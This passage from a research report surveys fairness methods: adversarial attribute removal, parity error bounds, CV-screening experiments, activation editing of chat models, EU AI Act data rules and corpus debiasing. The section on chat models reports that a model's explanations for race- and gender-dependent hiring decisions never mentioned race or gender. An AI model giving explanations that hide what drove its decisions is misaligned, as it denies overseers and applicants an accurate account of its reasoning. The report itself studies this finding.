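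They trained separate models on datasets of 100,000 and 25,000 tweets. They tested each model on African American English tweets from its own dataset and on 20,000 more from a separate dialect collection, all of which they assumed to be harmless. The table shows the percentage of these tweets that the models wrongly flagged. "Offensive" includes tweets labelled abusive.

| Training set | Test tweets | Offensive, before | Offensive, after | Hateful, before | Hateful, after |
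|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Same dataset | 20.94 | 17.69 | 3.23 | 2.60 |
| 100,000 | Dialect collection | 16.44 | 14.29 | 5.03 | 4.52 |
| 25,000 | Same dataset | 38.27 | 42.59 | 0.70 | 2.06 |
| 25,000 | Dialect collection | 23.68 | 24.34 | 0.28 | 0.83 |

With the larger training set, the adversary reduced false alarms by a tenth to a fifth. Overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%, while the average F1 across classes rose slightly.

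False alarms increased with the smaller training set. Xia and colleagues consider this result unreliable because annotators had marked 97% of that dataset's African American English test tweets as toxic, leaving only 49 on which a false alarm was possible. But the same model also did slightly worse on the 20,000 separate tweets, so the small test set can't be the whole explanation. If the training labels were similarly skewed, the model had few examples of harmless tweets in the dialect to learn from.

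Xia and colleagues report false positive rates only for tweets in African American English, so their results don't show whether the gap between these and other tweets narrowed. A model that flagged fewer tweets of every kind would also produce fewer false positives on African American English. The dialect labels came from an automatic classifier, and some of the toxicity labels were wrong. If annotators marked harmless tweets as toxic, the actual false positive rates are higher than those in the table.

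Adversarial training also hid the dialect only partly. The adversary's accuracy at predicting dialect fell by 2 to 10 points, and longer training sharply reduced the hate-speech classifier's accuracy. Using several adversaries hid the dialect better but did not necessarily reduce false alarms, which is further evidence that leakage can fall without errors falling.

### What demographic parity costs

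Hiding gender completely would guarantee demographic parity. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019), Zhao and Gordon calculate the minimum number of errors that parity requires when base rates differ.

For one group, let b be the base rate and r the rate of positive predictions. The two rates can differ only because of mistakes. False positives raise r above b and false negatives lower it, so

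r − b = false positives − false negatives

where both kinds of error are shares of the whole group. The group's error rate is their sum, which can't be smaller than their difference:

error ≥ |r − b|

Adding the errors for men and women gives

error_men + error_women ≥ |r_men − b_men| + |r_women − b_women|

Under demographic parity, r is the same for both groups. The distance from b_men to r plus the distance from r to b_women is at least the distance between the two base rates. Therefore

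error_men + error_women ≥ |b_men − b_women|

The census paper by Beutel and colleagues gives base rates of 30.6% for men and 16.5% for women. The two groups' error rates must then add up to at least 14.1 percentage points, so at least one group must have an error rate of 7.05% or more. The paper's counts imply a base rate of 10.9% for women, which would raise the minimum sum to about 19.6 points.

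The choice of r determines who bears these errors:

| Positive predictions in each group | Men's minimum error | Women's minimum error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5% | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 20% | 10.6 | 3.5 | 14.1 |
| 30.6% | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Men make up 67% of the census records. Putting all the unavoidable errors on men would lower overall accuracy by about 9.4 points, while putting them on women would lower it by 4.7. Maximising overall accuracy under parity therefore favours putting the errors on women, the smaller group. These errors would be women wrongly predicted to have high incomes.

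The same calculation helps explain why hiding gender might not equalise results on the biographies. In the training data, 9.4% of the women and 0.8% of the men are nurses. If a model labels 5% of each group as nurses, it can correctly label at most 53% of the female nurses but could correctly label every male nurse. Parity and equal opportunity could both hold only if the model also mislabelled many more men as nurses.

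When parity is only approximate, the minimum sum is the difference in base rates minus the parity gap. Zhao and Gordon tested this on census records with base rates of 31.0% and 11.3%, using an adversary with four weights. The last column is calculated here from those base rates, and all results are in percentage points.

| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Difference in group errors | Parity gap | Minimum sum |
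|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 27.5 | 11.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 11.6 | 19.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 10.6 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 11.2 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

At a weight of 5, the parity gap fell from 18.9 to 3.2 points, while overall error rose by only 0.9 points. The original model already made many errors, so the theoretical minimum error was well below its actual total. Increasing the weight to 50 added 3.5 points of error and hardly improved parity.

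The difference between men's and women's error rates stayed at about 11 points throughout. Zhao and Gordon describe it as gradually decreasing, but it was nearly the same at the highest weight as without an adversary. They also prove an upper limit on this difference, which is the sum of three things:

- how unpredictable the labels are in each group
- how far the groups' representations differ
- how much the best decision rules for the two groups disagree

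Hiding gender reduces only how much a model can rely on it. Error rates for men and women can still differ if the labels are noisy or the same features mean different things for each group.

### Why equalised odds escapes the bound

Equalised odds lets the groups receive positive predictions at different rates, so the last step of the derivation doesn't apply. Let t be the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, both equal across groups, with t at least as large as f. As in the earlier census calculation, the parity gap is (t − f) times the difference in base rates. Subtracting it from that difference leaves a minimum error of

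(1 − t + f) · |b_men − b_women|

This falls to zero as t approaches 1 and f approaches 0, so better predictions no longer conflict with the fairness criterion.

Zhao and colleagues cite this to justify training a separate adversary for each label, though removing a theoretical obstacle doesn't make a classifier accurate. They also prove that if representations match across groups within each label, no classifier built on them can have a parity gap larger than the groups' difference in base rates.

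Equalised odds also does not guarantee equal overall error rates. With t = 0.6, f = 0.1 and base rates of 30.6% and 16.5%, the model is wrong about 19.2% of the men and 15.0% of the women. The error rate is higher for men because the model misclassifies 40% of high earners but only 10% of everyone else, and a larger share of men are high earners.

### New applicants and new tasks

A representation's fairness guarantees depend on the data later users apply it to. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can guarantee fairness for every possible population. Lechner and Ben-David (2022) published the same argument as *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations*.

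If a classifier accepts some people and rejects others in a population that includes both men and women, it must treat some man differently from some woman. In a second population, where every man has the same features as that man and every woman has the same features as that woman, the classifier accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other, which is a demographic parity gap of 100 points. The same gap is therefore possible with any representation that allows a decision other than accepting or rejecting everyone.

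Real applicant pools rarely differ this much. If no subset's share of its group changes by more than 5 points, any classifier's parity gap can grow by at most 10 points. A weaker guarantee can therefore hold under small changes, but the original designer can't know how different a later employer's applicants will be.

Changing the task is a problem for equalised odds even if the people stay the same. Lechner and colleagues consider two tasks with different labels, where at least one task has unequal base rates between groups. They prove that no representation can allow perfect predictions on both tasks and also force every classifier that uses it to satisfy equalised odds on both.

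In the hiring example, 40% of the men and 20% of the women are qualified. Suppose half of each group would repay a loan, and repayment is independent of qualification. A representation that supports perfect hiring decisions must encode who is qualified. A lender using that representation could give loans only to qualified people, accepting 40% of the men who would repay but only 20% of the women who would.

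This lender ignores the better information about repayment. Lechner and colleagues call such a user malicious, as opposed to one who only wants accurate predictions. An accurate lender with perfect information would satisfy equalised odds. The two-task result therefore shows that protection against every possible user is impossible, but not that an ordinary user would be unfair.

The guarantee that Madras and colleagues give for later tasks doesn't contradict these results, because it covers only parity and assumes the same population.

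### Effective or harmless

In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues ask when removing information about the protected attribute can improve predictions. They divide the input into features caused by the condition the model should detect and features caused by the protected attribute. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the lesion belongs to the first kind and the surrounding skin colour to the second. They call data biased if the features caused by the protected attribute help predict the label even when the other features are known.

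They would like removal to have two properties:

- **Effectiveness:** it removes information about the attribute that an ordinary model would have encoded.
- **Harmlessness:** it keeps all the information that helps predict the label in the test data.

They assume that a well-trained model encodes only features that help it predict the training labels. Such a model would encode skin colour only if the training data were biased, so removing skin colour can be effective only in that case. Removal can be harmless only if skin colour doesn't help predict the test labels, which requires unbiased test data. If the training and test data come from the same distribution, either both are biased or neither is, so removal can't be both effective and harmless.

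The assumption is doubtful for pretrained text encoders. DeepMoji encodes race because of its earlier training, whether or not race helps with the new task. When Akbari and colleagues hid race on balanced tweets, sentiment accuracy fell by only about one point. Removing information the task doesn't need can leave accuracy nearly unchanged, even when the test data resemble the training data.

The theorem does fit a difference between the results for the tweets and the biographies. Adversaries raised accuracy on the tweets, where only the training data are skewed, but lowered it slightly on the biographies, where the training and test sets have similar proportions.

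Jones and colleagues tested their theory on five collections of medical images, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and images of the eye. Attributes such as sex, race and age gave 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. For each, they trained on the original data and on three versions with an added bias against one group:

- **Presentation:** they blurred half of the group's images that showed disease.
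- **Prevalence:** they deleted half of the group's images that showed disease.
- **Annotation:** they relabelled half of the group's diseased patients as healthy.

The experiments compared ordinary training with an ordinary adversarial method and one that takes account of the label, using five random seeds each, for a total of 660 training runs. When the training and test data came from the same distribution, the ordinary adversarial method never clearly improved accuracy for either group, and sometimes reduced it.

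They then trained on the biased versions and tested on the original data. Removing the attribute helped the disadvantaged group mainly when its images had been blurred and the attribute was easy to predict from an image. It did little for the other two biases. When the attribute was hard to predict, removing it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups, probably because the features that reveal it are hard to separate from signs of disease. The method that accounts for the label showed the same trends.

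These experiments used the same adversary weight on every dataset for each method, so tuning it for each dataset might have improved some results. Removing the attribute may also work better on text, because dialect and gender are often easy to predict from it. The skew in the tweet data is a form of prevalence bias, yet adversaries improved accuracy on that data. The skew is also stronger than the one Jones and colleagues created by deleting half of one group's positive cases.

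### If accuracy is not the main goal

Defenders of removing the attribute can reply that equal treatment or privacy sometimes matters more than accuracy on biased labels. For example, an employer may not want to reproduce old hiring decisions, and a company may want to share representations without revealing people's race.

This answers Zhao and Gordon's bound when errors in the labels create the difference in base rates. In the earlier example, where assessors wrongly failed half of the 40 qualified women, a model that accepts the 40 qualified people in each group makes no real mistakes. Against the recorded labels, its error rate is 20% for women and 0% for men, the minimum the bound allows. But if the base rates really differ, as they may for a disease, the errors are real and people may go without treatment.

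The reply answers only part of Jones and colleagues' argument. They distinguish enforcing parity from improving performance, and their theorem concerns only performance. When the test labels have the same bias as the training labels, lower measured accuracy may not mean worse decisions. But their experiment with wrong training labels used the original labels for testing, and removal still did little. Hiding a patient's sex gives the model no information about which patients the annotators mislabeled, so biased labels alone are not a good reason to expect removal to work.

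Privacy is still a good reason to hide the attribute despite Shen and colleagues' results, because leakage is then the harm itself, whether or not error gaps shrink. But most of their methods hid very little. A newer method for tabular data does better. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) measures leakage by AUC, the probability that an attacker ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing. It reports an AUC of 0.542 for the protected attribute with gradient reversal at λ = 25. AUC for the task label fell only from 0.834 to 0.805, but that was at λ = 0.7, so these figures don't show how much accuracy was lost at λ = 25.

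Demographic parity is also a coherent goal, provided researchers don't present it as equal accuracy. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (2025) removes most of the sensitive information from BERT representations and evaluates the result by parity alone, leaving equalised odds to future work. Cabello and colleagues see reducing stereotyped associations as a way to prevent stereotyped text, whether or not doing so closes performance gaps.

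The reply doesn't address Lechner and colleagues' result, because parity itself depends on who applies. An employer that gives up some accuracy for parity still has to remeasure acceptance rates when the applicants change.

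## Hiring: adversarial training and attribute removal on current models

An employer that trains a model to score CVs usually has only its own past assessments as labels. If the assessors marked women down, the model can learn to do the same. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested whether adversarial training can prevent this and compared it with deleting gendered words from the text.

### Training on scores that penalise women

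Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic CVs, with 19,200 for training and 4,800 for testing. Each CV combines invented facts about education, experience and languages with a biography from *Bias in Bios*. *Bias in Multimodal AI* (2020), which introduced the dataset, calculates a suitability score as a weighted sum of such facts plus a little random noise. The dataset's creators chose the weights after consulting a recruitment expert, and gender does not affect the score. *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (2023) describes a second set of scores, with a penalty subtracted from women's scores. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained all their models on the penalised scores and used the unbiased ones only for the final evaluation.

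The nine pretrained encoders ranged from GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector, to BERT, RoBERTa and two OpenAI models. Gender could be predicted from the original biographies with 97% to 99.5% accuracy, depending on the encoder. After scrubbing, which removes names, pronouns and titles, accuracy was still 74.5% to 80.2%. De-Arteaga and colleagues' classifiers were less accurate on similarly scrubbed biographies, but the researchers had balanced men and women within each occupation. FairCVdb is balanced only within four broad sectors, so a person's exact job may still be a clue to their gender.

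To measure fairness, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys took the 100 people with the best unbiased scores and checked how many of them were in the model's own top 100. This share is the recall, another name for the true positive rate. The published rates imply that the 100 people were 49 men and 51 women, which gives these counts for two of the encoders:

| Encoder | Treatment | Men found (of 49) | Women found (of 51) | Recall gap |
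|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | None | 44 | 18 | 0.545 |
| RoBERTa | Adversary | 44 | 35 | 0.212 |
| RoBERTa | Scrubbing | 39 | 34 | 0.129 |
| RoBERTa | Both | 43 | 32 | 0.250 |
| OpenAI large | None | 47 | 24 | 0.488 |
| OpenAI large | Adversary | 47 | 29 | 0.391 |
| OpenAI large | Scrubbing | 42 | 36 | 0.151 |
| OpenAI large | Both | 41 | 37 | 0.111 |

With RoBERTa, the adversary nearly doubled the number of qualified women found, without reducing the number of qualified men found. Scrubbing left a smaller gap between men and women, but only because the model found five fewer men. With OpenAI's larger model, the adversary helped much less, and scrubbing was clearly better for women.

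Using both treatments gave RoBERTa a larger gap than scrubbing alone and OpenAI's model a smaller one. These differences come from a handful of people. With groups this small, chance alone gives each gap a standard error of roughly 0.09, so the averages over all nine encoders are more informative:

| Treatment | Average recall | Average recall gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.538 |
| Adversary | 0.761 | 0.310 |
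| Scrubbing | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Both | 0.784 | 0.187 |

The adversary reduced the gap for every encoder on the original biographies. On scrubbed biographies, it reduced the gap for five encoders and increased it for four. It raised women's recall for seven of the nine, but men's recall rose more on average. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that adversarial training complements scrubbing but can't replace it, which fits these averages.

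After scrubbing, gender was easiest to predict from OpenAI's larger encoder, but that encoder's fairness gap was about average. With the adversary, it had the smallest gap of all the encoders.

### Why a lower error can be worse

Suppose a man and a woman have identical CVs that deserve a score of 0.70, but the assessors gave him 0.70 and her 0.60. A model that can infer gender learns to predict those scores, so its measured error is zero. A model that can't infer gender has to give both applicants the same score. If it predicts 0.65, its average error is 0.05. An employer who can only compare predictions with the assessors' scores would therefore rate the second model as worse, even though it correctly ranks the applicants as equal.

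Rebalancing the data doesn't solve this problem. Reweighting the CVs doesn't change their labels, so a model that can infer gender still fits both labels perfectly.

Untreated GloVe had the lowest average error against the biased scores in the study (0.029) but the highest recall gap (0.627). OpenAI's larger model had the highest error on scrubbed biographies (0.087), but its recall gap was only 0.151 and its average recall was better than GloVe's.

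A high error is no proof of fairness either, since a poor model also has one. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys therefore chose their models using two measures, neither of which needs unbiased scores:

error + α · KL

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the distributions of the model's scores for men and women differ, and is zero when they are identical. For each of several values of α, they searched for the settings with the lowest total. They discarded any model that another beat on both measures, and any whose error exceeded that of the model chosen for accuracy alone by more than 30% for original biographies or 10% for scrubbed ones. They then chose the remaining model with the lowest KL. Because the error limits differed, the comparison between original and scrubbed biographies isn't perfectly even.

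They chose the models without an adversary in the same way, so the models in the rows marked "None" were also selected partly for fairness. A model chosen without regard to fairness might have had larger gaps.

FairCVdb also makes hiding gender look more effective than it might be on real applicants. Men and women in the dataset are equally qualified by design, and the bias is a penalty on women as a group. If a model can't infer gender, it spreads the penalty over everyone, which lowers the scores but leaves the ranking mostly intact. Removing the attribute did little in Jones and colleagues' medical images, where only some of one group's labels were wrong. Real assessors may similarly be biased against only some women, such as those with a career break.

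The biographies also contain little that affects the true score beyond the person's line of work, so an adversary can remove a lot from the text without losing anything useful. In a real CV, a single sentence may reveal both gender and relevant experience. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys acknowledge that real CVs are noisier and contain a wider range of clues to gender, and that the method needs testing on them before anyone uses it.

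### Finding the words that carry the bias

The study extends the work of Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, who used the same dataset with BERT and RoBERTa. Their adversary was similar, but with a fixed weight of 0.1. Their other method used the biased model itself to find the words to delete:

1. Train a scoring model on the biased scores.
2. Measure how much each word contributes to a CV's score, using a technique called integrated gradients. It moves from a blank text to the real one in small steps and adds up each word's effect on the prediction.
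3. Collect the most influential words for each gender and job sector, and pick out those that are related to gender and not to the job.
4. Replace these words and all names with a blank token, then train the model again.

The method found the pronouns that De-Arteaga and colleagues had removed by hand, as well as less obvious words. In the education sector, "husband", "children", "psychology" and "health" were influential for women, while "technology", "engineering" and "economics" were influential for men.

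Peña and colleagues then compared shortlists of 500 people. These are the results with BERT, in per cent:

| Training | Women on the shortlist | Men's recall | Women's recall | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased scores | 51.4 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 78.2 |
| Biased scores | 30.6 | 87.6 | 54.8 | 71.2 |
| Biased scores, words removed | 49.2 | 74.4 | 76.4 | 75.4 |
| Biased scores, adversary | 45.8 | 86.4 | 79.6 | 83.0 |

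As in the later study, removing words gave the more equal result, while adversarial training found more qualified people. Deleting a word such as "engineering" probably also removes some information about the job. Adversarial training didn't completely hide gender. When Peña and colleagues plotted the model's internal vectors, men and women still formed separate groups within each sector.

Oddly, the adversary, trained on biased scores, had better recall than a model trained on the unbiased ones. Peña and colleagues suggest that removing gender made the model focus on the other features. But relying on gender would not have helped the model trained on unbiased scores either. The plain models may have needed more tuning, in which case part of the adversary's gain is unrelated to fairness.

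Peña and colleagues also apply the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law. A selection rate for one group that is below 80% of another's counts as evidence, but not proof, of discrimination. Both of their methods passed. In the later study, no adversary passed on the original biographies, and only two of the nine encoders passed with scrubbing alone. That study's shorter list of 100 people is probably part of the reason, because a fixed penalty tends to remove a larger share of women when the cut-off is higher.

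### Editing race and gender inside chat models

An employer can also ask a chat model whether to interview someone, without training a model. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this with 111 real CVs from information technology. They gave each CV names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, then compared how often the model recommended an interview for each group. This measures whether otherwise identical CVs get equal treatment, but not equal opportunity, because nobody had recorded which applicants were qualified.

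Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the average race gap was at most about 2 points in the four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as the employer's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the text for Meta, the gap rose to almost 12 points in one model. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also had race gaps of 6 to 9 points once details were added. The gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, even after the researchers deleted Meta's statements about diversity.

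Asking models to explain their decisions did not expose the problem. Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 CVs depending on the name and pronouns, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks therefore edited the activations, the numbers that a model computes for each piece of text at each layer. Their method is a form of linear erasure:

1. Run the model on synthetic prompts about people of different races and genders, and average the activations for each group.
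2. Subtract one group's average from the other's, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u for race and another for gender.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. When the model screens a CV, move every activation v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If the average position along the race direction is 3 for one group and 1 for the other, every activation moves to the midpoint, 2, along that direction. Simpler projections move activations to zero instead, which left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers in early tests.

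The table shows interview rates with the Meta text, averaged over the four instructions. The last column is the change in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Rates are in per cent and changes in percentage points.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 79.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 66.9 | 67.1 | −3.7 |
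| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 86.9 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9 | 45.5 | 33.2 | 32.7 | −0.1 |

Editing nearly closed the average race gap in all four models. It also reduced the gap when the only clue to race was membership of the alumni network of a college such as Howard University, a historically Black institution. In that test, the gap for Gemma-3 12B went from 7.6 points in favour of the Black-associated colleges to 2.2 points in favour of the other colleges.

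The averages look better than some of the individual results because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With one of the four instructions, editing Gemma-3 12B increased the gap in favour of women from 3.6 to 5.4 points. The 5.4-point gap is a difference of 12 decisions out of 222 per group, so it may be due to chance.

Editing can also change how many candidates a model recommends for interviews. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in overall interview rates mainly to correcting bias. This explanation fits Mistral, whose rate for Black candidates fell to about its rate for White candidates. It fits Gemma-3 12B less well, because both groups' rates rose, by 19 points for White candidates and 8 for Black candidates. An employer would have to check whether the additional candidates are worth interviewing.

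Adversarial training changes a model's weights, and the adversary can learn new clues as the encoder changes. Editing changes the model's activations along one fixed direction for each attribute, without changing the weights. It has no λ to tune, needs no data on real applicants to find the directions, and can be switched off. But it requires access to the activations, so Karvonen and Marks could not apply it to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini.

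They measured decisions, not leakage, and here too decisions can change without leakage falling. Simai and colleagues added a gender direction to the activations of Llama-2-7B to make it prefer words for the opposite gender. The edited model did so in 92.6% of cases, but a new classifier could then identify the original gender with 99.3% accuracy, up from 78.1% before the edit. The edit probably revealed gender because it pushed the activations for men's and women's texts in opposite directions. Moving both groups to a midpoint avoids this problem, but other directions may still carry information about gender.

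### Later tests of chat models

Later studies support the finding that chat models can be biased in hiring, but they don't test the remedy. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) reused Karvonen and Marks's CVs with seven models. They had a language model propose attributes that might affect decisions, created versions of each CV with and without them, and tested for differences. They looked for biases that the models rarely mentioned in their explanations, and found gaps of about 3 to 5 points in favour of women and Black candidates. In many other cases, the models did cite gender or race as a reason, which Karvonen and Marks had not seen.

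The size and direction of the bias depend on the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models with 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the applicant's name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points and male names by 1.9. None of the newer models significantly favoured White or male names, and most favoured Black or female ones, by up to 3.0 points for race and 5.8 for gender. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant race or gender gap.

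That last result is encouraging, but Gao and colleagues used short prompts with little information about the employer, and Karvonen and Marks found that kind of test too easy. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found a slight preference for women and non-White candidates. They suspect the preference comes from the later stages of training, when developers try to correct biases.

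The direction of the bias also depends on the country and the groups. Tan and colleagues found that 18 models tended to favour markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men on the nameless CVs from Singapore. An adjustment that favoured women would suit only one of these settings. Moving both groups to a midpoint doesn't require knowing which one the model favours, though someone still has to choose the groups.

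*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) adds some evidence that internal directions affect hiring decisions. It derives a direction for expertise by comparing CVs that suit a job with CVs that don't. Pushing activations along this direction noticeably changed the hiring rates of all the models tested. But an earlier attempt to erase race from two small models, which Karvonen and Marks cite, only halved the bias and worked poorly on new prompt templates. The evidence for editing therefore comes mainly from Karvonen and Marks's four open models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

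### EU rules on data for hiring systems

The EU's AI Act treats many AI recruitment systems as high-risk. Its data rules require providers, the companies that develop them, to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps this duty but changes the timetable and permits wider use of sensitive data.

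European data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. Gender is not on the list. A company that trains an adversary to predict gender therefore needs to meet only the ordinary data protection rules, while one that predicts ethnicity also needs a special legal basis. The new artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* provides one if the processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The main conditions are:

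- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The company limits reuse of the data, protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation, and controls who has access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

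The first condition may affect the choice of method. Karvonen and Marks used synthetic prompts to find their race direction, so a company that can do the same may struggle to justify using real applicants' ethnicity for that step. It might still need real ethnicity data to check the results. The deletion rule could also make it harder to repeat those checks, which matters because a model's fairness can change when the applicants change.

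The earlier permission covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to employers that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, but does not require these additional groups to look for bias.

The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They postpone the duties for high-risk hiring systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The permission to process sensitive data already applies, so that providers can prepare. In late 2026, a provider may use ethnicity data to correct a hiring model under these conditions, but the AI Act does not yet require it to look for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems on the market before December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Systems intended for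 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

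## Changing the text that language models are trained on

The hiring methods either edit a finished model or train new layers on top of one. Changing the pretraining text could instead stop some associations between groups and traits from forming. Researchers have rarely tried this because each version of the text needs its own model, and pretraining BERT once takes more than 500 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, cut this to about 30 hours by training a BERT-like model on far less text.

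Their corpus comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to build good language models from small datasets. The corpus has about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has encountered, and includes speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Llama 3, by comparison, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

### Two tests of stereotypes

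Trhlik and colleagues measured bias with two standard tests. StereoSet checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped completion of a text than to one that contradicts the stereotype. CrowS-Pairs does the same with pairs of whole sentences. Each score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the stereotyped version the higher probability, so 50 means no overall preference. The researchers averaged the two scores, and measured performance by averaging the scores on three tests of grammar and basic world knowledge.

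A model can also score 50 because it has learned too little to show a preference. Models that performed better also tended to be more biased, with a correlation of 0.833 across nine BabyLM models and 0.753 across 16 standard ones. A drop in the bias score is therefore hard to interpret without the performance score.

The tests are also a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. Trhlik and colleagues cite earlier studies that found only a limited correlation between test scores and bias in actual tasks, which fits Cabello and colleagues' results on stereotyped associations and unequal performance. The small models aren't capable enough at language for more demanding tests. None of the corpus experiments shows whether a classifier built on one of these models would recognise male and female nurses equally often.

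### Can a small model stand in for BERT?

The first argument for the substitute is that its corpus has imbalances similar to those in BERT's. Male terms make up 2.07% of the BabyLM text and female terms 1.03%, compared with 1.83% and 1.30% in a reconstruction of BERT's corpus. The BabyLM text is also more toxic, despite its focus on children. Automatic classifiers labelled 3.12% of its sentences toxic, compared with 0.95% in the reconstruction.

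The second argument is that the two models respond similarly to debiasing. Trhlik and colleagues applied the same debiasing methods to both pretrained models, including linear projection and further training on gender-swapped text, and recorded how each method changed bias and performance. The two models' changes had a canonical correlation of 0.981. This is the correlation between a weighted mix of the bias and performance changes in one model and a weighted mix of those in the other, with the weights chosen to make the correlation as high as possible. A high value means that the models respond in related ways, though the changes may differ in size.

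The statistic also tends to be high when there are few data points, because it is calculated using the weights that make it highest. The paper describes about eight treatments. By this report's own calculation, eight pairs of unrelated changes would give an average of about 0.68, so 0.981 is still impressive. A second BabyLM model, trained for 1,500 passes through the data instead of 20, reached only 0.796 with BERT, and unrelated changes would produce a value that high about three times in ten.

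A larger gap in the argument is that Trhlik and colleagues applied every treatment in this comparison after pretraining, rather than pretraining BERT itself on altered text. The correlation therefore doesn't directly test whether the small model predicts BERT's response to a new corpus. For that, they rely on agreement with earlier published experiments. They recommend using the small models to find promising methods, which researchers should then check on larger models, and note that BERT-like models can't replace models that generate text.

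### Six altered corpora

Trhlik and colleagues trained the small model on the original corpus and on six altered versions. They plot the effects as curves but do not give numbers for most of them.

| Corpus | Change to the text | Bias | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-swapped copies added | 59% more text | Clearly lower | Slower at first, then close to the original |
| Random copies added (control) | 59% more text | Slightly lower | Same drop as with swapped copies |
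| Toxic sentences rewritten | Targeted 3.39% of sentences | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| Toxic sentences deleted | Targeted 3.39% of sentences | Clearly lower | Slightly lower |
| Other sentences deleted (control) | Same number deleted | Smaller reduction | Same drop as with toxic sentences deleted |
| Gender and race swapped at random | 84.9% of passages changed | Lower than with gender-swapped copies | Slightly higher |

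The first method, counterfactual data augmentation, adds a gender-reversed copy of every sentence that contains a gendered word, so "she is a nurse" also appears as "he is a nurse". A control that duplicated the same number of random sentences slowed learning just as much but reduced bias much less, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the reduction in bias. Four runs with different random seeds gave similar curves.

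Every model trained for about 140,000 steps, regardless of corpus size. This amounted to 20 passes through the original text but only about 12.6 through a corpus 59% larger, which may be why both enlarged corpora slowed learning.

The swapped copies make male and female terms equally common both overall and around words such as "nurse". A corpus could have equal totals and still describe nearly all nurses as women, which is the same problem that reweighting tries to solve in labelled biographies. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately or try intermediate degrees of balance.

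To reduce toxicity, they first had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite the toxic or hateful sentences while keeping the meaning. This reduced bias surprisingly little, and they suggest that the rewriting may have brought Llama's own style and biases into the corpus. Deleting the sentences reduced bias more. Deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences did not reduce bias as much, so they conclude that removing toxicity itself reduced the bias.

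Another possible explanation is that toxic sentences often mention a group of people, and deleting the sentences removes those mentions, while rewriting can keep them. A model trained on less text about a group may have weaker stereotypes simply because it has learned less about that group. A better control would delete non-toxic sentences that mention the same groups equally often.

The last method also used a language model to rewrite text, but it changed references to people instead of the tone. It split the corpus into passages of 128 tokens and replaced a reference to gender or race in each with a randomly chosen alternative. Gender changed in 79.0% of passages and race in 5.9%. Qian and colleagues (2022) introduced the method and pretrained RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, on text altered this way. Trhlik and colleagues also found less bias and slightly better performance, using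 about 1/800 of the computing. They suggest that this method worked better than gender-swapped copies because it adds more variety and covers race.

### Changing only the last part of pretraining

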